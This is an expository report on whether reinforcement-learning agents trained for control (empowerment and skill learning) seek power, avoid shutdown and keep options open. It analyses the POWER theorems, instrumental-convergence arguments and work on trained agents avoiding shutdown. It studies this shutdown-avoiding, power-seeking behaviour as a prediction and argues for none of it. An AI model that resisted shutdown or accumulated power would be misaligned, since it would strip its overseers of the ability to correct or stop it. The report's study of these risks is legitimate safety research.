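# Do agents trained for control, without a task, seek power and keep their options open?

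## The question and the quantities it turns on

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, by rewarding some of the things it does. Usually a designer writes the reward for a particular task. Since the mid-2000s, some researchers have dropped the task and studied control alone, where an agent scores well when its own choices make a recognizable difference to its surroundings. Some AI safety researchers have long argued that capable agents of almost any kind will protect themselves, gather resources and keep their options open. Whether agents trained only for control behave that way is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one, and the answer depends heavily on what "control" means.

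An agent can be trained to use the control its position offers or to accumulate control. A wheeled robot trained for the first starts in the hallway of a building and practises until it can do many distinguishable things from there, such as driving to the kitchen, driving to the loading bay or rolling down the stairs. A robot trained for the second looks for the spot in the building from which it could do the most, and stays there. The difference matters if rolling down the stairs wrecks the robot. The first robot still benefits from learning to do it, because the wreck is an outcome unlike any other, provided that someone repairs the robot and carries it back to the hallway. For the second robot, the bottom of the stairs is the worst place in the building, because a wrecked robot can do nothing from there. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast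 with a hiker, who can walk down one of many trails from a peak ("exerting control") or climb to the peak and stay there ("being in control").

### Skills, occupancy and bits

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is and which doors are open. An *action* changes the state, perhaps with some randomness, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In an *irreversible state*, the agent can no longer reach some of its earlier options. The extreme case is a *terminal state*, which the agent can never leave and which researchers often use to model death or shutdown. Training usually runs in episodes, and after each episode a *reset* returns the agent to its start state, whatever happened.

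A *skill* is a policy selected by a code, written z. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) feeds the code and the current state to a neural network, so that one network can produce many behaviours. The method draws a code at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end.

To compare skills one needs a summary of where each of them goes. The *occupancy* of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state:

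ρ(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(the state at time t is s)

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later steps count in the measure. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot starts in the hallway, enters a room after one step and stays there. The hallway then gets 0.1 of the robot's occupancy and the room gets 0.9.

*Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For example, the robot might have two skills and use a fair coin flip to choose which one to run. If one skill always ends in the left room and the other always ends in the right room, an observer who sees only the final room learns how the coin fell, which is one bit. If both skills end in the same room, the observer learns nothing. If the floor is slippery and each skill ends in the other skill's room a quarter of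 the time, the final room reveals only about 0.19 bits. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) gives this figure for a noisy two-symbol channel with the same error rate.

The general formula compares the occupancy of each skill with the occupancy averaged over all skills:

I(Z;S) = average of log₂ [ ρ(s | z) / ρ(s) ]

The average is over codes and the states that each skill visits. In the example with the dry floor and γ at 0.9, it is 0.9 bits rather than 1, because an observer can't learn anything about the skill while the agent is in the hallway. With N equally likely skills that never share a state, I(Z;S) reaches log₂ N, so doubling the number of skills adds one bit. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) calls methods that train skills to maximize I(Z;S) "mutual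 information skill learning", which this report shortens to *skill learning*.

### How a classifier becomes a reward

Nobody can compute these occupancies exactly in a large world. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, got round the difficulty by using the symmetry of mutual information. Asking how much the skill reveals about the state gives the same number as asking how much the state reveals about the skill, and a second network can learn to answer the latter. This network, a classifier, sees a state and outputs a probability q(z | s) for each code. The agent's reward is

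r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that code in the first place. The agent earns a positive reward when the state makes its current skill easier to identify than blind guessing would.

The slippery floor example shows why this works. If the robot ends up in the left room, a classifier that has learned the true odds assigns probability 3/4 to the "left" skill, up from 1/2 beforehand. The reward is log₂(0.75/0.5), or 0.58, when the robot ends in the intended room, and log₂(0.25/0.5), or −1, when it slips. The robot slips a quarter of the time, so the average reward is 0.19, which equals the mutual information. An overconfident classifier that put 90% on the likelier skill would lower the average to about 0.06. For any classifier, the average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information.

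Training alternates between the two networks, so the classifier gets better at recognizing the skills and the skills move toward states where they are easy to recognize. Gregor and his co-authors showed the classifier only the final state, and their agent learned 30 behaviours that ended in different parts of a small grid. Eysenbach, Gupta and their colleagues scored every state and also rewarded each skill for acting as randomly as it could while remaining recognizable. They fixed p(z) as uniform, because a learned p(z) soon favoured a few skills and the rest got little practice. With no task and no reward term favouring running over falling over, a simulated two-legged runner called half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over.

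The lower bound can badly underrate a new set of skills that differs from the current set, even if the new set is more diverse, because the classifier has learned to recognize the current skills (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2025, *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*). A low score after training is therefore weak evidence that a situation offers little control, since the agent may have failed to find the skills.

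### Effective and potential empowerment

The idea of rating a situation by the control it offers is older than these methods. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, looked for a measure that would apply to any animal or machine. They observed that money gives a person more options, that social status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and that players of the board game Othello do better, other things being equal, when they have more moves available. Counting actions would not capture this, since two actions may have the same result. They instead treated the agent's next n actions as a message and its sensor reading n steps later as the received signal. Empowerment was the capacity of that channel, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could achieve:

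Empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; sensor reading after n steps)

Empowerment is zero when nothing the agent does affects what it senses. Klyubin and his colleagues noted that an agent could raise its empowerment by moving to places where it is high or by changing its own sensors and actuators. Their experiments dealt only with the sensors and actuators.

Because the formula takes a maximum, it describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. In his doctoral thesis, Capdepuy called empowerment "a potential quantity" and distinguished it from the information an agent actually sends with the controller it has. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra made a related distinction between learning the options available in a state and moving to the state with the most options.

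They also replaced fixed sequences of actions with policies that react to what happens, which can reverse the ranking of states. One of their test worlds has an open square where a wrong move drops the agent into a trap, and where moves sometimes fail at random. An agent that commits to a sequence in advance soon loses track of which moves are safe, so the original measure scores the square lower than a corridor at the edge. If the agent can instead see where it is before each move, it can cross the square safely, and in the test it learned to reach many different places there.

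*The Geometry of Empowerment* gives current definitions of both quantities in terms of skills. Let π stand for a whole set of skills, s₀ for the state where they start, and S₊ for a future state drawn from their occupancy. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information that this particular set achieves from s₀:

Effective(π, s₀) = I(Z ; S₊ | S₀ = s₀)

*Potential empowerment* is the largest value that any set of skills could achieve from there:

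Potential(s₀) = max over π of I(Z ; S₊ | S₀ = s₀)

Effective empowerment measures a set of skills, while potential empowerment measures a state. Skill learning maximizes effective empowerment, usually from a fixed start state with resets. An *empowerment-seeking policy* is a separate policy that doesn't take a skill code z as input. Its reward at every step is the potential empowerment of the current state.

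If we ignore the discount and assume that the kitchen and the loading bay are perfectly distinguishable outcomes, the two skills that reach them give one bit. Adding a fall down the stairs as a third skill gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so skill learning gains 0.58 bits by including it. Once the robot is wrecked at the bottom, every skill has the same result and potential empowerment is zero. An empowerment-seeking policy would therefore collect 1.58 bits at each step in the hallway and nothing after a fall, even though the option to fall contributes 0.58 bits to the hallway's score.

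The names used in the literature don't reliably show which quantity an author means. Levy and colleagues use "empowerment" for the objective of their skill-learning method. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) insist that skill learning is not empowerment, though it can be used to estimate empowerment. They train a second policy to seek states where that estimate is high.

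### What instrumental convergence predicts

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources, because these means serve most goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted those tendencies. A chess-playing machine, for instance, could use more computing power and could not win games if it were switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the claim, and Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized it using a measure of states called POWER.

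Researchers disagree about how much the claim predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in it but doubts that it is useful for prediction, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further, concluding that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of the claim strong enough to support the case for catastrophic risk.

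Agents without a task are an odd test of this claim, since it concerns means to some further goal. An empowerment-seeking policy has control itself as its goal. If it gathers resources, that shows that resources increase its empowerment, measured in bits, but not that an agent with a different goal would gather them too. In skill learning, each skill's goal is to be recognizable, so the argument applies only to the extent that survival or resources make a skill easier to recognize.

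There are three predictions to test. The most basic is that agents avoid irreversible states, especially terminal ones. The second is that they seek positions of high influence, which includes collecting resources when those resources widen the range of things they can do. The third is that they learn dangerous skills along the way. This prediction does not depend on reasoning about means and ends, because an agent rewarded for producing distinct effects has a reason to produce harmful ones simply because they are distinct. It can conflict with the first prediction, since breaking something beyond repair is both a distinctive skill and an irreversible step.

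There are several kinds of evidence, each with different limits. Proofs apply to ideal optimizers. For example, the 2021 analysis by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine assumes a discrete set of states and ignores the errors that neural networks make in learning. In a world of a few dozen squares, researchers can compute potential empowerment directly, so the results don't depend on whether training succeeded, but they may not carry over to larger worlds.

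Deep-learning experiments use larger environments, but each covers only one, with rules and measurements that the experimenters chose. For instance, Ji and colleagues report house-building in the survival game Crafter, where they defined control as control over the agent's inventory.

Measurements on deployed language-model agents come closest to the systems that people worry about, but provide the least evidence about causes. These models learn from both human writing and rewards for completing tasks, and either could lead a model to keep its options open. Researchers cannot tell which is responsible without comparing the model's behaviour with that of a model trained differently.

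## What the power-seeking theorems say, and whether they cover agents trained on skills

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, so a proof of it has to cover many goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) do this for reinforcement learning by fixing an environment, varying the reward function and examining what the optimal policies have in common. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy maximizes the discounted total of those numbers. Their theorems apply to environments with finitely many states and to agents that optimize perfectly.

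### POWER

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a given reward function R, the *optimal value* V(s) is the discounted total that the best policy collects from state s onwards. Averaging V(s) over many reward functions almost gives the measure they want, but the average has two flaws. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it is already in, which it can no longer influence, and it tends to grow without limit as the discount γ approaches 1. Their measure, POWER, corrects both:

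POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [ V(s) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, and the factor in front turns a discounted total into a weighted average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In a terminal state with reward r, the agent collects r at every step, so V(s) is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, which averages 1/2. If the agent can instead stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, it will choose the state with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With k such states to choose from, the highest reward averages k/(k + 1).

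Options that the agent can only partly use add less to a state's POWER. In one example, the agent can stay in its current state but has to leave the neighbouring state after every visit. The current state's POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

These values depend on assuming uniform rewards. If every reward function gives reward only in the terminal state, then the terminal state has the highest POWER. A general theorem has to hold whichever reward functions are likely.

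### The permutation argument

A far-sighted agent at a junction can choose between two doors. One leads to shutdown, which is a terminal state, and the other leads to an office, where the agent can settle at the desk or by the window. If the reward is 3 for shutdown, 2 for the desk and 1 for the window, shutdown is best. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and the desk makes entering the office best. The same swap works on every reward function that makes shutdown best, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. Therefore, at least as many reward functions make entering the office best as make shutdown best.

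The argument does not work in reverse. If the reward is 1 for shutdown, 2 for the desk and 3 for the window, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the desk still leaves the office as the best choice. Of the six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3, the office is best in four and shutdown is best in two.

The trade is possible because the office's options contain a copy of shutdown's options. In general, one set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states turns the second set into part of the first.

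The permutations of a reward function are all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues say something is true for "most reward functions" if, among the permutations of every reward function, the cases in its favour are at least as numerous as the cases against. An even split is therefore enough. The definition gives every permutation equal weight, although Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some than others. The theorems count possible goals and do not estimate how likely any real agent is to have a given goal.

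### Keeping options open and avoiding terminal states

The main result on options compares two actions. If the options that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow the other, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions, at every discount rate. This assumes that the agent can reach the states that follow only through these two actions. Under a different assumption, that the agent cannot return to its starting point after choosing the action with fewer options, the action with more options also leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions of rewards. Turner and colleagues suggest, for example, that a robot crossing a room that contains a vase would usually do well not to break it immediately, since breaking it only removes options.

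The results on terminal states rely on a weaker condition than exact copies, which are rare in realistic environments. They apply to an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the state or loop where it ends up matters. For any given state, most reward functions lead such an agent to settle elsewhere, provided it can settle in at least one other state. The effect grows with the number of alternatives. If the agent could settle in any of a thousand states, and their rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is best for only one reward function in a thousand.

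The agent may still pass through the given state, just as a robot may cross the middle of a room without stopping there. But an agent that enters a terminal state stays in it, so for most reward functions the best policy never enters it. The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, without its usual score. Running into a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings within reach.

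Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### When POWER is a detour

Optimal policies can tend towards states with less POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly at random, the action that leads to more POWER is optimal only a third of the time.

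A small map of one-way roads reproduces these numbers. From a fork, one road leads to an inn, where a traveller can settle for good or continue to a crossroads. The other road leads straight to the crossroads, where the traveller can go on to settle in either of two towns. When γ is close to 1, the inn has POWER 3/4 because it gives access to three places to settle, and the crossroads has POWER 2/3 because it gives access to two. But the inn is the best place to settle for only a third of reward functions. For the others, going through the inn delays the traveller's arrival somewhere better.

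An empowerment-seeking policy on the same map would instead go to the inn and stay there, whatever the towns were like. Ignoring the discount, potential empowerment is 1.58 bits at the inn, 1 bit at the crossroads and zero in either town. An agent with an ordinary goal collects options in order to use one of them, and afterwards its POWER may be as low as possible. This is consistent with the theorems, which describe which way optimal policies tend to turn and where they tend to end up, but do not predict that an agent will keep a powerful position.

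### Where POWER and empowerment come apart

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER measures control better than empowerment does. They criticize the original version of empowerment, from Klyubin and colleagues, which looks exactly n steps ahead. In a deterministic world, this version of empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results.

One complaint is that n is arbitrary and unrelated to how much the agent cares about the future. Another is that the measure may never converge as n grows. Suppose an agent in a hub can step into either of two rooms but has to return to the hub on the next step. At the hub, the measure is 1 bit when n is odd, because the agent could end up in either room, and zero when n is even, because it must be back in the hub. The measure therefore never converges, whereas POWER at the hub approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

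The definition that Ji and colleagues use resolves both complaints because it replaces the fixed horizon with the discount γ. The hub's potential empowerment is then γ/(1 + γ) bits, which rises smoothly to half a bit as γ approaches 1. Someone still has to choose γ, but POWER also requires that choice.

Turner and colleagues' remaining complaint is that the original measure can miss how one choice limits the next. Suppose an agent walks through one of two doors and then settles in one of two gardens. In a restrictive building, each door leads only to the garden on its own side. In a flexible building, each door leads to both gardens. After one step or several, the agent has two possible positions in either building, so the original measure gives 1 bit for both. But an agent that wants the left door and the right garden can have both only in the flexible building.

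Ji and colleagues' definition does not solve this problem, because it involves only one future state. The state at a random moment can show which door the agent used or which garden it chose, but not both, so the two buildings still score the same. The solution is to measure control over the whole path, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) do in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They let each action depend on everything that has happened so far. In a deterministic world, their measure is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths, which gives 1 bit for the restrictive building and 2 for the flexible one. Turner and colleagues anticipated a similar fix but still preferred POWER, because it builds on optimal value.

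Repaired measures can still disagree with POWER about which of two states is better. Ji and colleagues give an example in which one state offers two reliable actions and the other offers three unreliable ones. Suppose each reliable action always reaches its own terminal state, while each unreliable action reaches its own terminal state 85% of the time and otherwise slips into one of the other two. Ignoring the discount, the reliable state has more empowerment (1 bit against 0.83), but the unreliable state has more POWER when rewards are uniformly random (0.69 against 0.67). The third option raises the agent's expected reward by more than the slips reduce it, but the slips also lower empowerment because they make it harder for an observer to tell which action the agent chose.

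Such disagreements are fairly common. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random states, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes, and scored them by empowerment and by how reliably an agent could attain each outcome if it wanted to. In this one-step setting, the attainment score ranks states just as POWER would if each reward function rewarded a single outcome. The average rank correlation between the two scores was 0.58, which means they ranked roughly four out of five pairs of states in the same order.

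The measures tend to agree in that setting because every outcome is somebody's goal. They can disagree completely when the agent can control many things that nobody cares about. In another of their examples, a person who has three steps at a board of seven switches has 9 bits of empowerment but cannot attain any of four goals. A different interface lets the person attain all four with only 3.7 bits. POWER would also count control over the switches if it averaged over reward functions that depended on them, so the result depends on which goals the average includes.

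### Why the theorems do not cover a control objective

The theorems compare a reward function with its own permutations. An agent trained for control has one particular objective, so we need to ask which behaviour that objective rewards.

An empowerment-seeking policy's objective has the form the theorems require, since its reward is a fixed number for each state. But the theorems describe what would happen if those numbers were shuffled among the states. Under most shuffles, the best policy avoids a given terminal state. Under some, that state gets the highest number and the best policy heads straight for it. Nobody trains an agent on the shuffled rewards. With the original reward, the policy avoids terminal states and keeps the robot away from the stairs for the same reason, which is that empowerment is by definition low where the agent has little influence over what happens next.

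Part of the mathematics also applies to agents trained on skills. If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much potential empowerment as the second. This is because relabelling states does not change mutual information, so every set of skills available at the second state has an equally distinguishable counterpart at the first. Unlike the result for POWER, this one is not limited to "most reward functions".

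Skill learning is further from what the theorems assume, because it has no fixed reward for each state. The reward a skill gets in a state depends on where the other skills go. If every skill sends the robot down the stairs, finding it at the bottom gives no information about which skill was running, and the reward there is zero. If only one of N equally likely skills does so, finding the robot there identifies the skill with certainty, and the reward is log₂ N bits, the maximum for any state. So there are no fixed rewards to permute, and permuting the states achieves nothing because the mutual information stays the same.

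One could freeze the classifier and treat a single skill as an ordinary agent with a fixed reward function. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine proved that skills learned this way are optimal for some reward functions. But training favours reward functions that send skills to different places, rather than picking them at random. A skill that heads for a terminal state could therefore turn up in every training run, even if only one reward function in a thousand would favour it.

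Requiring skills to be distinguishable does lead to a similar result, for a different reason. If observers can identify every skill perfectly from where it ends up, at most one skill can end in any given terminal state. Most skills would then avoid that state, as most reward functions do in the theorems, but this is no reason to expect that all of them will.

### From useful to pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that power would help most agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that most agents would pursue power. The strongest, and the one behind fears of catastrophe, is that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away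 with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

An agent whose goal is control pursues it directly, so we don't have to show that finding control useful would lead the agent to seek it. An empowerment-seeking policy also has no other values to restrain it unless its designers add some. We would still need an argument that this leads to catastrophe. Each extra bit of empowerment requires doubling the number of distinguishable outcomes, so going from a million to two million adds no more than going from two to four. Whether another bit is worth fighting for depends on the environment and on what the agent could lose.

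Thorstad also objects to counting permutations. An agent acts on the values it has, and the existence of many permutations of those values does not show that it could easily have had one of them. It is not luck that someone values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her, rather than the reverse. Turner and colleagues concede part of this point, noting that designers try to specify good reward functions rather than arbitrary ones. The objection is strongest for agents trained for control, because their designers chose the objective deliberately.

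In one of his challenges to the theorems, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the permutation argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could neutralize dangerous agents by giving them access to it. Defenders of the theorems might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much alike and value them accordingly. Thorstad sympathizes with that reply, but points out that it abandons the counting used to argue that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

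An empowerment-seeking policy has no such way out, because empowerment counts every distinguishable state, however trivial the differences. If Dreamland had 1,024 distinguishable states, each one step from all the others, its potential empowerment would be nearly 10 bits for γ close to 1. The policy would enter if the world outside offered less, and it would never leave. This suggests that such agents might be easy to distract. It also limits the prediction that they avoid irreversible states, since they have reason to take an irreversible step that leads to more control.

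### Ranking options without knowing the goal

Tarsney studies agents that maximize expected utility in a finite decision tree, a setting outside reinforcement learning. He defines an agent's power as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. An agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first makes available everything the second does and more. If the first option enlarges the set in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Tarsney argues that survival usually meets at least the weaker condition, because an agent that survives can do nothing, which leaves the world roughly as it would have been without the agent.

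Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A "veto" lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one terrible outcome prefers the veto, which guarantees success, over the boost, which succeeds with probability 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance rather than 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which option gives more power in a sense that predicts behaviour.

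This objection largely disappears when control is the goal, since potential empowerment assigns a number to every state. Ignoring the discount, the veto is worth 0.42 bits and the boost 0.21, so an empowerment-seeking policy takes the veto. But the number of bits depends on the designers' choices about which outcomes count as different and how far ahead the agent looks, so predicting what the agent will do requires knowing those choices.

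Tarsney's framework is no easier to apply to skill learning than the theorems are. It assumes that each outcome has a fixed utility, but an outcome's value to a skill depends on what the other skills do.

### Trained agents

Real agents are produced by training and are seldom optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems to a wide range of imperfect decision-makers, provided they are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing their parameters can redirect them from one choice to another.

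Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, used this extension to study which goals an agent could have learned in training. They assume that the agent learns some goal and consider every reward function under which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. For example, if the coin in a platform game is always at the end of the level, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end will behave identically until someone moves the coin.

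Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and from which it cannot reach any state that it saw in training. Training has not constrained the rewards of the unseen states, so the permutation argument applies to them. If the agent can reach n states that it could revisit indefinitely, and it cares enough about the future, it avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, or 90% when n is 9. To turn this fraction into a probability, they assume that training is equally likely to produce each of those goals, one of several simplifying assumptions they leave for later work to relax.

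Training for control narrows the range of possible goals only if the agent learns the intended one. If it rates states by their potential empowerment, we don't need to count possible goals to predict that it avoids shutdown. But suppose that in the training world, holding a key always increases control. The agent might learn to value keys instead, and it would behave the same way in training. In a new world without keys, Krakovna and Kramar's result would apply to it as much as to any other agent, under the same assumptions.

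Their idea of a learned goal fits skill learning less well, because whether a network trained on skills avoids shutdown depends on which skill code someone later gives it.

How reward is counted after shutdown also matters. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown once, while Turner and colleagues count the reward for a terminal state at every step forever. Similarly, a skill that ends in a terminal state might be rewarded for being recognizable once, or at every remaining step of the episode, depending on how the experimenters set up the training.

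Agents trained on skills can still gain power without moving to a better position. Turner and colleagues note that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the best policies an agent knows, rather than the best that exist. In their example, the agent could settle in any of five places. With uniform random rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the places scores 3/4, and one that can reach all five scores 5/6. The difference between this version of POWER and the original is roughly the difference between effective and potential empowerment.

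Learning more skills from the same hallway raises this practical kind of power, and Ji and colleagues prove a version of this claim. In worlds with discrete states, if rewards are random and treat all states alike, the average reward of an agent's best skill is at least a fixed fraction of the mutual information between its skills and the states they reach. The guarantee fails if the rewards depend mainly on things the skills do not control, because an agent can then have many distinguishable skills and still gain almost nothing by choosing among them.

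## Proofs about skill training and irreversible outcomes

The POWER theorems rely on shuffling rewards among states, but skill learning has no fixed rewards to shuffle. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine instead analysed skill learning by asking which occupancies an agent can achieve and which of those an ideal set of skills would use. They wanted to prepare agents for later tasks, but their results also determine how an agent with ideal skills behaves around a terminal state.

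### Skills as corners of a polytope

An occupancy is the share of time the agent spends in each state, so one can plot it as a point with one coordinate per state. In a world with three states, these points lie in a triangle, and each corner represents spending all the time in one state. The agent usually can't achieve every occupancy in the triangle, because it spends some time in its starting state and the world limits where it can go next.

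The occupancies an agent can achieve form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. If two occupancies are achievable, so is any mixture of them, because the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose between their policies. The agent's average reward is a weighted sum of the occupancy's coordinates. Therefore, for any reward function, some corner of the polytope gives the highest average reward, and each corner is the best point for at least one reward function.

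To find where the skills lie, Eysenbach and his co-authors write the mutual information as an average distance between each skill's occupancy and the occupancy averaged over all skills:

I(Z;S) = average over z of D( ρ(· | z) ‖ ρ ), where D(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) × log₂ [ p(s) / q(s) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric but is enough like a distance for the geometric argument to hold. Maximizing the average divergence moves skills outwards to the corners. A skill that sometimes ends in one room and sometimes in another is a mixture of two purer skills, and replacing it with those two raises the mutual information.

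All the skills in an ideal set are also equally far from the average. If one were farther, running it more often would raise the mutual information. For the same reason, no achievable policy is farther from the average than the skills are. Ji and colleagues describe potential empowerment as the radius of the polytope the agent can reach from its current state.

Requiring all skills to be the same distance from the average occupancy limits how many there can be. The average occupancy has |S| − 1 free coordinates, where |S| is the number of states, and the common distance is one more unknown. Each distinct skill adds an equation, so |S| skills determine all the unknowns. Barring coincidences, there are therefore at most |S| distinct skills, and any extra codes duplicate them. The polytope can have far more corners. With four actions and ten states, it can have up to 4¹⁰, or about a million,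 of which an ideal set uses at most ten.

An ideal set of skills visits every state the agent can reach, including every terminal state, even though it leaves out some corners. This follows from the distance formula. If no skill visited some reachable state, a policy that did visit it would be infinitely far from the average, but the mutual information can't exceed log₂ |S|.

If only the final state of each episode counts, the same argument gives a minimum for how often episodes end in a terminal state D. Suppose some policy is certain to end in D, and a share q of all episodes ends there. That policy's distance from the average is log₂(1/q), which can't exceed the maximum mutual information, C bits. So q is at least 2⁻ᶜ, which is at least 1/|S|. In a world with a thousand states, at least one episode in a thousand ends in D.

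These results describe ideal skills, each with its own parameters. In practice, the skills share one network, which may be unable to represent some occupancies. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add in *Task Adaptation from Skills* that high mutual information does not guarantee diverse and well-separated skills.

### A world with one terminal state

A world with four states, A, B, C and D, illustrates the result. From A, B or C, the agent can move to any other state or stay where it is. D is terminal. Every episode starts at A, and an observer sees only the final state.

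The final state can take four values, so the mutual information is at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits. It reaches that maximum only if each skill always ends in the same state and all four final states are equally common. A quarter of the episodes must therefore end in D, regardless of episode length. A set of skills that leaves out D can reach only log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, so avoiding the terminal state lowers the maximum by 0.415 bits.

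Discounted occupancies give nearly the same answer. From A, the polytope has four corners, which correspond to staying at A or moving at once to B, C or D and remaining there. The occupancy from visiting B for a while before entering D is a mixture of two of these. When γ is 0.9, the best set of skills achieves 1.63 bits and runs the D skill in 25% of episodes. Leaving D out reduces this by 0.37 bits. For an agent that starts in D, the polytope is a single point because only one future is possible.

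This is why an empowerment-seeking policy behaves differently in the same world. When empowerment is measured by final states, A, B and C each have 2 bits and D has 0, so the policy never enters D.

D also has the lowest POWER. From A, the agent can settle in any of four states, so with independent uniform rewards A has a POWER of 4/5 and D has 1/2. But for a quarter of reward functions, D has the highest reward, and a patient agent with one of those reward functions goes to D and stays there.

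The two quarters measure different things. If designers built many agents with random reward functions, about a quarter would enter D and the rest never would. A single network trained on skills contains all four behaviours, so running it with random codes sends it to D in a quarter of episodes. Over ten episodes, the chance of at least one ending in D is 94%. Most policies can therefore avoid a terminal state even when every ideal set of skills includes a skill that enters it.

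Training favors entering D only if there are enough codes to cover every state. With 50 equally likely codes, the best division sends 12 or 13 of them to each of the four states, including D. With only three codes, any three different end states give the maximum of 1.585 bits, so the objective neither rewards nor penalizes including D. Three of the four possible sets of end states include it.

More skills take an irreversible step when it leads to more states. If D is replaced with a one-way door into a room of six states, each one step from all the others, there are nine possible final states, and two-thirds of the ideal skills go through the door and can't come back. The final-state objective counts the final states on each side of the door and gives no weight to whether the agent can return.

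### Final states and whole paths

Researchers have also scored the entire trajectory, rather than just the final state or each state separately. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) cites Joshua Achiam and colleagues for this approach. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, points out that an observer who sees the whole path can distinguish two skills that end in the same state if they cross different areas. Several skills can then end in D, and the observer can still tell them apart.

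In the four-state world, each distinct path can be a separate skill, and the mutual information is greatest when all paths are equally likely. There are 3ⁿ paths of n steps that avoid D and (3ⁿ − 1)/2 that end in D.

| Steps | Distinct paths | Share entering D at once | Share ending in D | Cost of leaving out D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.415 bits |
| 2 | 13 | 1/13 | 4/13 | 0.531 bits |
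| 3 | 40 | 1/40 | 13/40 | 0.567 bits |
| Many | (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/2 | tends to 0 | tends to 1/3 | tends to 0.585 bits |

Longer episodes make the agent less likely to enter D at the beginning, because entering early gives up all the paths it could still have taken, while entering on the last step gives up none. Of the 13 three-step paths that end in D, nine enter it on the third step and one on the first. But as episodes get longer, the total share of skills that end in D rises from a quarter towards a third.

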